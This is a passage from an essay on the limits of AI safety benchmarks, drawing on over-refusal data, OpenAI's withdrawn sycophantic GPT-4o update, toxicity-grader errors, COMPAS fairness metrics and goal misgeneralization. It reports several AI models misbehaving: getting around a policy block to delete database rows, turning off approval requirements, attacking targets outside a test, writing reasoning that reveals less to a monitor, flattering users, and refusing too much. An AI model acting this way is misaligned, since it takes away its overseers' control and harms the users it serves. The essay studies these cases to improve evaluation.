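The model refused violent and sexual requests at almost the same rate, but the estimate for sexual content is seven times higher because people ask for it more often. A failure on self-harm may do far more damage, which is why the full calculation needs $S$. The estimate also assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test items.

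Yu and colleagues then work out a yearly cost in dollars, for copyright claims against a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten requests:

| Quantity | Evidence | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | GPT-4 Turbo failed on about 0.6% of a benchmark's copyright requests when testers used known jailbreaks | $10^{-2}$ |
| Share of requests that use a jailbreak | 9,845 of 1,039,785 in WildChat | $10^{-2}$ |
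| Lawsuits per copyright complaint | 3,944 lawsuits against about 2 million takedown notices a year | $10^{-3}$ |
| Requests a year | 3.65 million | $10^{6.5}$ |
| Typical damages | $31,591, from 202 US awards | $10^{4.5}$ |

The product is about $10,000 a year, or nearer $13,000 without the rounding. Yu and colleagues call the calculation illustrative, and some of its steps are weak. For example, the number of lawsuits per takedown notice differs from the number per infringement, because many infringements never lead to a notice.

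The choice of damages matters more. The awards range from roughly $345 to $2.9 million, and $31,591 is the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. An expected loss should use the average award, which a few very large awards pull upward. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the average is about 13 times that middle value, and the yearly cost is above $150,000. Yu and colleagues deliberately chose typical damages to show ordinary exposure, so their figure is a poor guide to how much money a company should set aside.

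In the formula, a better score reduces expected harm proportionally only if $C$ and $S$ stay the same. If $B$ halves but attackers respond to the stricter model by trying twice as many jailbreaks, the expected harm doesn't change.

### Fixed questions and new phrasings

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University, combines five safety benchmarks into one score. Four of them mostly test whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found that on three of these four, the models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average. Nearly every model passed almost all the items, so the three benchmarks could hardly tell the models apart.

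Saturation of this kind is common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29. In safety this is partly good news, because most models now refuse the plain versions of these requests, and a weak model would still stand out. But it is only weak evidence that models refuse the same requests when they are reworded. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that benchmarks usually judge each prompt separately, so they miss cases where a small rewording that keeps the meaning flips a model between accepting and refusing.

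Users aren't limited to the wording on the list, and people who want a harmful answer will keep rephrasing their request until it works. Some defences for image classifiers had the same weakness and failed once someone designed an attack for them. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would further widen the gap between the score and the hazard.

Fixed tests differ in how well they predict results on new prompts. In *SSP-Bench*, the average of the fixed tests had a near-zero correlation with results on newly generated attacks, but the correlation was −0.06 for LlamaGuard-1 and 0.68 for WildGuard. Four of the five refusal tests had correlations of 0.5 or more. A developer choosing among fixed tests could therefore check which ones have predicted results on new prompts, although a test that did so for one set of models may not for the next.

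A model can also score well by refusing too much. The Qwen 3.5 models in *SSP-Bench* scored 98–99% for safety on the generated prompts, but answered only 78–84% of harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones. Across all the models, safety scores and wrongful refusals had a correlation of 0.84. Refusing to tell someone how to kill a process on a computer, for example, does not protect them. Benchmarks for wrongful refusals can mislead too. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that a model that looks well balanced on one benchmark may refuse far too often on another.

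### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that had passed the company's tests. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

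The update had gone through several kinds of check:

- **Tests on stored questions**, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. A sycophantic model can harm a user who means no harm at all.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new model.
- **Conversations with expert testers** produced the only warning. Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though most of their concern was about tone and style.

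OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company decided that the testers' impressions did not outweigh the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

The users' trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had also started rewarding in training. OpenAI believes that this change probably made the model more agreeable. The trial also used users' preferences and usage patterns, but people tend to like agreement, so the fault that the training had encouraged was likely to improve the trial's results.

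Defenders of benchmarks can treat this as a case for more of them. Ren and colleagues had already included a test for sycophancy in 2024. OpenAI had discussed the risk but hadn't made testing for it a condition of release. After the rollback, it began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

Expert testers noticed a problem before OpenAI had measured it. OpenAI also acknowledged this, and promised to block launches based on qualitative evidence even when the measurements look good. A new sycophancy test will help with sycophancy, but the next unwelcome trait may also lack a test.

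All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, published a week after the release. The account includes no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became or how many people the model harmed, and OpenAI described its explanation of the causes as an early assessment.

### When the grader is wrong

Much of the research on offensive language used one automatic grader, Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw released in 2017. It scores a text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, defined as language rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might drive people out of a discussion. In 2021 researchers at DeepMind tested what happens when a developer optimises that score.

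Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tried several ways to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic. One was to remove documents with high Perspective scores from its training data. Another was to generate up to four continuations of a prompt and keep the one that a separate toxicity classifier scored as least toxic, or the first that it scored as safe. To measure toxicity, they had the model continue each prompt 25 times and counted the prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5.

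| Model | After toxic prompts | After harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest filter on training data | 41% | 17% |
| Filter on outputs | 31% | 5% |
| Both | 8% | 1% |

The best earlier method had reached 49% and 17%, so this was a clear improvement on the benchmark. Human raters recruited by Welbl and colleagues also found the treated models less toxic, and methods with lower automatic scores generally had lower human scores. But most of the continuations that still scored above 0.75 after strong treatment were false alarms. Of the passages from the strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

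As with rare trojans, most flags are false alarms once real cases become rare. Suppose the grader catches 90% of toxic passages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 20% of a model's passages are toxic, about one flag in twelve is wrong, but if a developer cuts that share to 1%, about two in three are. The developer can then lower the score further mostly by removing harmless text that the grader wrongly flags.

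Some of that text was by or about minorities. Welbl and colleagues measured how well the model predicted tweets in African-American English and in the English more typical of white Americans. Its prediction error was already higher for African-American English (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering the training data widened the gap. Filtering also hurt performance more on text about female actors than on text about male actors. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found a similar loss for African-American English and for text that mentions minority identities. They traced it to datasets in which such language happened to appear alongside toxic comments, so detoxification methods learned to avoid both.

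The grader also exaggerated a difference between the dialects. When the strictly filtered model continued tweets, 22% of the African-American English prompts led to at least one high toxicity score, compared with 14% of the others. Human raters gave the two groups average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error.

These experiments used a small model by current standards, but researchers kept using the grader. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that used or studied it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. When the same tool does both jobs, its mistakes can improve a model's score. For example, if it wrongly removes harmless discussion of gay people from the training data, the model produces less of that discussion, and the tool then gives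 its output a better score.

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study in which rescoring a standard set of prompts with a later version nearly halved the number labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on HELM, the general leaderboard from which HELM Safety descends, so some models moved up or down although they hadn't changed. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will close after 31 December 2026, and from then on nobody will be able to recompute the old scores.

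*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) chose an imperfect grader over newer and possibly better tools because researchers had studied its limitations thoroughly. This was sensible at the time because a new grader's mistakes might have been just as large and harder to spot. But the choice gave leaderboard users no way to correct a particular model's score for the grader's mistakes.

### One score for several behaviours

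HarmBench, which Hendrycks co-wrote, is the fourth refusal benchmark in HELM Safety. Models passed 67% of its items on average, so its scores could still distinguish between them. Stewart and colleagues used it to test whether its scores measure a single ability, refusing harmful requests.

Stewart and colleagues had HarmBench results for 81 models on 398 items. Of these items, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 place a harmful request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models graded each answer, and the researchers counted a pass only when both gave full marks.

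Their method comes from educational testing. It gives each model $i$ an ability $\theta_i$, and each item $j$ a difficulty $b_j$ and a value $a_j$ for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance of a pass is then

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

If refusal is a single ability, one $\theta$ per model should predict its passes and failures well. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results, fitted the formula to the rest, and checked its predictions against the hidden results. They also fitted a version with three abilities per model, one for each kind of item.

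The three-ability version predicted the hidden results better than the best single-ability version, giving the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 77% rather than about 72%. These percentages are converted from the error measure that Stewart and colleagues report. Ability on direct requests and ability on requests within scenarios had a correlation of 0.79. Copyright ability was less closely related to the other two, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.60, probably because reproducing a song lyric depends on whether the model memorised it, which has little to do with whether it refuses to explain how to make a weapon.

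The copyright items account for much of the result. When Stewart and colleagues removed them, using two abilities instead of one still gave better predictions in every trial, but the probabilities were about 76% with two and 75% with one. This suggests that "refuses harmful requests" is close to a single ability without those items. The stronger finding is that the copyright items, a quarter of the benchmark, measure something else.

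Because copyright items make up a quarter of the benchmark, the overall score can mislead anyone who tracks progress. A model that passes 60% of the ordinary items and 20% of the copyright items scores 50% overall. If its developer stops it from reciting copyrighted text and its copyright pass rate rises to 80%, the overall score rises to 65%, though the model is no less likely to help with a weapon.

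Comparisons between companies can go wrong in a similar way. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on overall refusal ability and found 13 items on which the matched models still differed. When they estimated a separate ability for each kind of item, only one of these differences remained. They caution that this doesn't rule out real differences between the companies, because the separate abilities could absorb them. The sample was small, with 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and the results might change with HarmBench's original grader instead of HELM's.

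Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined score may be good enough to rank models by overall safety. But it doesn't show whether one model is safer in a particular respect. Reporting the three kinds of item separately would take no extra work, since HarmBench already labels them.

### Gains that did carry over

The detoxification study also contains the clearest case of a benchmark gain that carried over to human judgment. Human raters, who had no part in training the models or the output filter, agreed that the treated models wrote less toxic text. Their agreement with the automatic score weakened as the treatment became stronger, because few toxic passages remained and the grader's mistakes made up more of the score. Welbl and colleagues doubted that pushing the score lower would help further. The benchmark therefore went from a useful guide to a poor one as treatment increased, which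 fits Hendrycks and Woodside's reading of Goodhart's law as a tendency that grows with optimization pressure.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studies wrongful refusals using training examples in which a model declines a request and gives its reasons. When the researchers removed the statement of refusal and kept only the reasons, models refused fewer harmless requests. This could have made the models less safe, so the researchers tested four model families on four other safety benchmarks, several of which include jailbreaks. Harmful answers did not rise consistently compared with training on the full examples.

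In both studies, the researchers checked the gain against evidence that the training had not optimised. Human raters could catch the automatic grader's mistakes. The additional benchmarks could reveal a method that worked only on the original wording, but not a hazard that all of them left out. Nor do results on four benchmarks show how a model behaves in use. The successes also involved behaviour that a reader can judge from the text. A person can see that a passage is insulting, but can't tell from one friendly answer whether a chatbot will encourage a troubled user over several months.

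Welbl and colleagues ran a fairly small human check, with 49 raters and, for each setting, 300 passages rated at least three times each. The Center for AI Safety's advice against human graders makes sense for a leaderboard that must score every new method, but a benchmark's makers could keep the automatic grader for routine use and have people check a sample whenever the best score improves a lot. Human raters would not settle every dispute, since those in the Welbl study agreed with one another only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement).

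## What algorithmic fairness learned from turning a value into a metric

Several years before the 2021 roadmap, researchers in algorithmic fairness had already turned a contested value into numbers. They study whether automated decisions treat groups of people justly. Like the safety researchers after them, they wanted definitions precise enough for a program to check, and they soon had datasets for comparing methods. Much of their early debate was about a single product.

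### The COMPAS dispute

American courts use risk scores to help decide who gets bail or parole and, in some states, how long a sentence should be. COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now Equivant), scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In May 2016 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica compared two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who had four juvenile misdemeanours, scored 8. Vernon Prater, who had committed two armed robberies and attempted another, scored 3. Borden did not reoffend, but Prater later committed grand theft.

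Two cases prove little, so the reporters also compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. They relied on two error rates:

- The **false positive rate** is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the tool had flagged as high risk.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of people who did reoffend but whom the tool had rated low risk.

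*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) restates the tool's error rates. The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and the false negative rate was 28% and 48%, respectively. Both differences disadvantaged Black defendants.

Northpointe replied with a different measure, the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend. This was about the same for both groups, a property called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica pointed to **calibration**, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked these claims on 6,150 of the Broward County defendants and found that both sides had their numbers right. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had predictive parity at any cutoff of 4 or higher,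 but its error rates were unequal at all cutoffs.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the disagreement follows from arithmetic. Take a group in which a share $p$ of people reoffend. Let FNR be the false negative rate, FPR the false positive rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flagged people who reoffend. The tool correctly flags a share $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group. Since these people make up a fraction PPV of everyone flagged, the wrongly flagged must amount to $p(1-\text{FNR})\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$. Dividing by the share who do not reoffend, $1-p$, gives

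$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 80% of the people a tool flags reoffend, and the tool misses 20% of reoffenders. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend.

| | Half reoffend | A fifth reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 200 |
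| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An innocent person in the first group is four times as likely to be labeled high-risk, although the label is equally reliable in both groups. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the tool had missed 48% of reoffenders in each group, and 59.1% of the people it flagged in each group had reoffended, the formula gives false positive rates of 37% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Chouldechova calculates that the tool would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders to lower the Black rate to the white rate without changing the predictive value.

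She preferred, at least in some cases, to let the predictive value differ between groups, for instance by setting separate cutoffs. Even a small difference in predictive value leaves much more room to balance the error rates. The choice affects how long people spend in prison. Under a simple rule that gives flagged defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest, the average gap in sentence length between members of the two groups who don't reoffend is the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the two sentences. With sentences of zero and twelve months and ProPublica's rates, that comes to about 2.6 months.

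Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They asked for calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both. Call those two averages $x$ and $y$. Calibration makes the average score of a whole group equal to its rate of reoffending, so $px + (1-p)y = p$, or

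$$y = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-x)$$

The same $x$ and $y$ can satisfy this for both groups only if the groups have the same rate $p$ or if $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that all three conditions can hold approximately only if one of these special cases approximately holds. The proof applies whether a person or a computer estimates the risk, so a human judge faces the same conflict.

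The theorem established a limit on what any tool could do, but it didn't determine which criterion a court should give up. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes the COMPAS dispute as a disagreement about values that its participants argued in mathematical terms. Predictive parity ensures that a score means the same thing for Black and white defendants, while equal error rates ensure that both groups are subject to comparable errors. Jacobs and Wallach object that when experts argue over formulas, the people most affected can't easily see that anyone has made a choice. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did cite the controversy in a ruling that upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing (The Washington Post, 2016).

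### What the formulas left out

A fairness formula usually describes only a model's inputs and outputs. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this can leave out the setting that determines whether people are treated fairly. For example, a risk tool scores a defendant, but a judge decides whether to release them. If a vendor guarantees that its cutoffs will keep racial disparity below some percentage, but judges overrule the tool for some defendants, the guarantee covers only the tool's recommendations, not who is jailed. Having a score may also change how judges make decisions. Sentencing has at least seven recognised purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, and a dangerousness score may lead judges to favour the one purpose it serves.

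Whether a decision is legal can also depend on the reason for it, which a metric based only on outcomes can't capture. An employer who dismisses someone because of her race breaks the law, but the same employer may lawfully dismiss her for another reason. Selbst and colleagues accept that formulas can be useful to particular groups of people in particular settings, and they call most individual papers in the field excellent on their own terms. But they worry that researchers will agree that a system with a fairness formula is fair, which "redefines the problem of fairness to one that a computer can solve". They argue largely from examples and the sociology of technology, so they identify ways to go wrong without showing how often each occurs.

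Jacobs and Wallach found problems with the quantities that go into the formulas. COMPAS defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but police don't arrest everyone who reoffends, and some of the people they arrest are innocent. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders more often in one group, the labels are wrong more often for the other, and a tool can look calibrated while predicting whom police arrest rather than who reoffends. Checking COMPAS against another tool that relies on arrests would give false reassurance, because both have the same flaw.

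An outside measurement can expose such a proxy, as it did in health care. American hospitals use models to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to the very ill. One model used predicted cost as a proxy for need. Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs, partly because they had poorer access to care, so only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues discovered this by comparing the model's estimates with patients' actual health, and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted cost.

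In 2021 Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues found similar gaps in four fairness benchmarks for language models, including CrowS-Pairs. The benchmarks use pairs of sentences, one meant to express a stereotype and the other not. They often lacked a clear statement of what they measured, and many items relied on ambiguous or unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is. A model's preference for one sentence over the other may therefore reveal little about prejudice.

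### The datasets that stayed

Fairness researchers needed datasets that recorded people's race, sex and some outcome, but few were public. The most popular was Adult, which has 48,842 records from a 1994 US Census survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A 2009 paper used Adult partly because it recorded sensitive attributes. More than 300 fairness papers had used it by the time *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced its origins.

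The $50,000 cutoff mattered a great deal. In 1994 it was the 76th percentile of income overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women, so a program that answered "below" for every woman would be right about 89% of the time. Models often do worse on disadvantaged groups, but a standard model was more accurate for Black people (91.4%) and women (92.7%) than overall (85%).

Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult data with exact incomes and varied the cutoff from $6,000 to $70,000. Making a model select equal shares of each group reduced accuracy much more at a cutoff of about $25,000, close to the median income, than at about $50,000. When researchers tested a method on Adult and reported a small loss of accuracy, the loss was small partly because of the cutoff. The size of the effect also varied greatly from state to state, and a model trained in one state could become more or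 less fair in another.

Ding and colleagues built replacements for Adult from newer census surveys, covering income, employment, health insurance, housing moves and commuting in every state. Their main income task keeps Adult's $50,000 cutoff so that people can compare new results with old ones, but researchers can also choose other cutoffs.

The COMPAS data had a similar history. ProPublica published it so that others could check its work, and researchers began using it to test new definitions and methods. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied a two-year limit to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which left too many reoffenders in the data. The rates of 51% and 39% are therefore probably too high, although the conflict between the criteria requires only that they differ. Researchers had used the data repeatedly, apparently without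 checking for such mistakes. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues concluded that measurement errors and the discretion of courts made data of this kind a poor basis for benchmarks.

Researchers have kept using COMPAS despite good criticism of it. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the case made by Bao and colleagues but still reports COMPAS results, because it improves on a method that earlier researchers had tested on that dataset. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) includes Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset because it considers them the field's de facto benchmark, and adds some of the newer census tasks. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* used COMPAS as its real-world example in October 2025. Each choice was reasonable for the researchers who made it, but together these choices kept a flawed dataset in use.

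Fairness research has also favored definitions that are easier to measure. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found that most of the studies it reviewed used measures that compare groups. Only two used counterfactual fairness, which asks whether a decision would have been different if the person had belonged to another group. Group measures need only a table of decisions and outcomes, while counterfactual fairness needs a theory of how race or sex affects a person's life.

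### What the metrics achieved

ProPublica had to count errors by race to make its case, and Northpointe used a different count to answer it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey that warns against using COMPAS as a general benchmark, still credits it with drawing attention to algorithmic fairness. Another gain was the impossibility results. Before 2016 a vendor could promise a tool that was fair by every measure, but now a buyer can ask which measures a tool doesn't satisfy.

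Audits also changed products. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on new versions, the three original companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by roughly 18 to 30 percentage points. The companies had fixed a defect that their overall accuracy figures had hidden, though accurate classification doesn't make every use of the software just.

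Fairness measures have since entered official guidance. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) list standards on bias from the engineering body IEEE and the international standards organisation ISO, as well as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. Alvarez and colleagues still call the choice of metric crucial, so people have to decide what to measure even when a standard requires measurement.

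Publishing fairness metrics does not ensure that people understand them. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) gave people a dashboard with four fairness metrics, chosen with the help of prospective users. Their accuracy in finding bias depended on how long they spent on the task, not on how well they understood the metrics. Some participants rushed, so the result may partly reflect low effort. The result still weakens the assumption that publishing several metrics will let the public settle the underlying choice.

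*Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness* proposes keeping fairness tests but no longer ranking models by them. It argues that a leaderboard encourages developers to build the "most fair" model, which can't exist because fairness requires different things in different uses. Tests are still useful for understanding a model when nobody combines the results to pick a winner. But dropping the ranking removes part of what was supposed to attract researchers to benchmarks, since a student can no longer point to first place.

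### How far the parallel with safety goes

The conflict between criteria carries over to AI safety, because Chouldechova's formula works for any yes-or-no label. Suppose a chatbot's filter blocks requests for help with hacking, and 20% of such requests are malicious on a platform for security professionals, compared with 2% on a general chatbot. If 80% of blocked requests are malicious on both and the filter misses 20% of malicious ones, it will wrongly block 5% of honest requests on the first platform and about 0.4% on the second. Honest professionals, who have the best reasons to ask, are wrongly refused about twelve times as often. A developer can equalise those errors only by letting at least one of the other two rates differ between the platforms, and a single safety score won't show which.

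The weights in safety scores also reflect choices about value, as with HarmBench's copyright items. Fairness research suggests that developers should publish and defend such choices. Safety researchers have started to borrow the measurement framework too, as they find that some safety scores don't measure what their names imply. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's tests to language models that grade other models' answers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) extends them to evaluations of agents, where faults can compound across several automated stages.

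People disagree less about values when it comes to the worst hazards. People with different ideas of justice can reasonably prefer different error rates, but almost nobody wants a chatbot to help with a biological attack. Disputes about such hazards are mostly about how likely the harm is and what evidence would reveal it. Safety researchers may therefore avoid some of the argument over definitions, but measurement remains just as difficult. For milder matters such as offensive speech or political advice, they face both problems.

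A larger difference is that fairness harms are already happening and leave records. ProPublica could match scores with the files of thousands of defendants, and Obermeyer's team could look up whether patients were ill. These outcome data were imperfect, but they came from outside the model, and in each case they exposed a fault that the designers' own measure had missed. Some safety problems can be checked in the same way, since an auditor can count wrongful refusals, leaked passwords or successful prompt injections in systems that people use today. But an error rate needs many cases, and there are none for a system that behaves well until people can no longer correct it. Waiting for the outcome, as the reporters did in Broward County, would mean letting the harm occur.

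## Why deception, power-seeking and misgeneralized goals are hard to benchmark

The fifth premise, that researchers can benchmark the hazards of advanced AI either now or step by step, faces five obstacles. Some come from the nature of the hazards, while better engineering may remove others.

### Lies, mistakes and excessive access

Deception is hard to benchmark because scoring it requires evidence of what the model took to be true. Suppose an office assistant built on a language model reports that last night's backup finished when it actually failed. The model may have misread a log file, or it may have registered the failure and deceived its user, and the message would read the same in both cases. Defining deception by its effects doesn't remove the difficulty, because a model that has absorbed a common myth also systematically produces false beliefs in its users.

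Hendrycks and Woodside define honesty in terms of belief: honest models output only what they "hold to be true". They preferred honesty to truthfulness because truthfulness also covers accuracy, and research that raises accuracy makes a model more capable in general.

A scorer can try to infer a model's beliefs from its behaviour. MASK, one of the tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Opus 5 model, compares the belief a model states with what it asserts under pressure from a user or from the developer's instructions. Counting the contradictions requires no theory of machine belief. But the method misses a model that gives the same false answer both times. Hendrycks and Woodside also report the complaint that such studies goad models into lying in contrived situations.

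Anthropic also describes a case that is hard to label. A policy block stopped Opus 5 from deleting rows in a company's live database, and the model got around the block without asking. Short descriptions of the model's internal activity, generated by an Anthropic tool, suggested that it had registered an approval the user never gave. If the descriptions are right, the model was mistaken about its permission rather than defying anyone.

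A benchmark for power-seeking needs a line between useful and excessive access. Hendrycks and Woodside write of gaining more power "than is necessary", but people rarely write down what a task requires. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of its staff's coding work in which a user asked Astra, the company's flagship model, for an hourly helper that would watch for failing code checks, fix tests and merge changes. Astra switched on every available action in the connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off the requirement to approve each one. The helper needed some of those permissions, but the user hadn't specified which.

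OpenAI uses a monitoring model that flags an action as seriously misaligned if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object, which is a matter of judgement. Across 54,218 tasks, the monitor raised 34 such flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model. A vague standard can still support a comparison if the monitor applies it the same way to both models. That is doubtful here, because the monitor relied on each model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in it. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from less revealing reasoning.

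Test designers can make it clearer which actions count as violations by stating what access is permitted. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it. Explicit limits make scoring easy, but they also change the behaviour being tested, and people at work seldom state limits so fully.

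### Goals that training cannot tell apart

CoinRun, the standard example of goal misgeneralization, began as a benchmark. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents cope with new levels, and its designers made it "tractable for existing algorithms". The agent starts on the far left, avoids obstacles and earns its only reward by reaching a coin on the far right.

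Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin. Let $R$ be a reward for reaching the coin and $R'$ a reward for reaching the right-hand end. In training, the coin always lay at the end, so for any run $\tau$ through a training level

$$R(\tau) = R'(\tau)$$

More levels of the same kind could never favour one goal over the other. The agent learned to move right because that goal was easier for its network to pick up.

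An ordinary score can hide a misgeneralized goal. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin was moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's score looks like partial success, but the agent kept moving to the right, past coins that were not in its way, and its small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

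"Move right" was one of several possible descriptions of the agent's behaviour, since it might have been heading for the wall beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went through it in all 114 runs in which it reached the wall. They also trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Pursuing either colour or shape would have earned the same reward in training.

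Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the problem also occurs outside games. They gave a language model ten examples of algebra problems, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. When they asked it to add 6 and 2, it asked for the value of 6 before answering. In another experiment, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose wrongly, the agent followed it even though it could see the penalties, and scored far worse than it would have by moving at random.

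Shah and colleagues don't assume that a model contains anything like a desire. They count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well. Langosco and colleagues go further and compare two probabilities for a run:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first is the probability of the run if the system is pursuing some reward $R$, and the second is its probability if the system is following some fixed rule of behaviour $d$. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. In a tiny grid world, a run to the goal's old position was millions of times more probable if the system was pursuing a reward, while a run in which it got stuck was more probable if it was following a fixed rule. This comparison comes close to a score for pursuing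 the wrong goal. But Langosco and colleagues concede that the weights are hard to choose and that the sums quickly become intractable in larger worlds.

The argument is most serious for very capable systems. Shah and colleagues imagine two such systems, one that does the task as intended and another that pursues a different goal but behaves well because its developers would otherwise shut it down. Both behave identically in training, so no training score can distinguish them.

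Varying the coin's position in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also found that more varied training prevented it in CoinRun. But the experimenters knew what to vary. If training happens to hold constant 20 features of the world that can each take two values, those features can combine in more than a million ways. Shah and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that learns before the COVID-19 pandemic that its user likes restaurants, and keeps booking them once the pandemic starts.

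No one knows how often this happens in practice. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to fail, and they want someone to measure what fraction of the features that stay constant in training cause trouble when they change. Even real cases can be ambiguous. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, gave advice on shoplifting, perhaps because its training had rewarded informative answers to harmless questions. But OpenAI had also told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so the raters may have rewarded harmful answers directly.

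### Models that recognise a test

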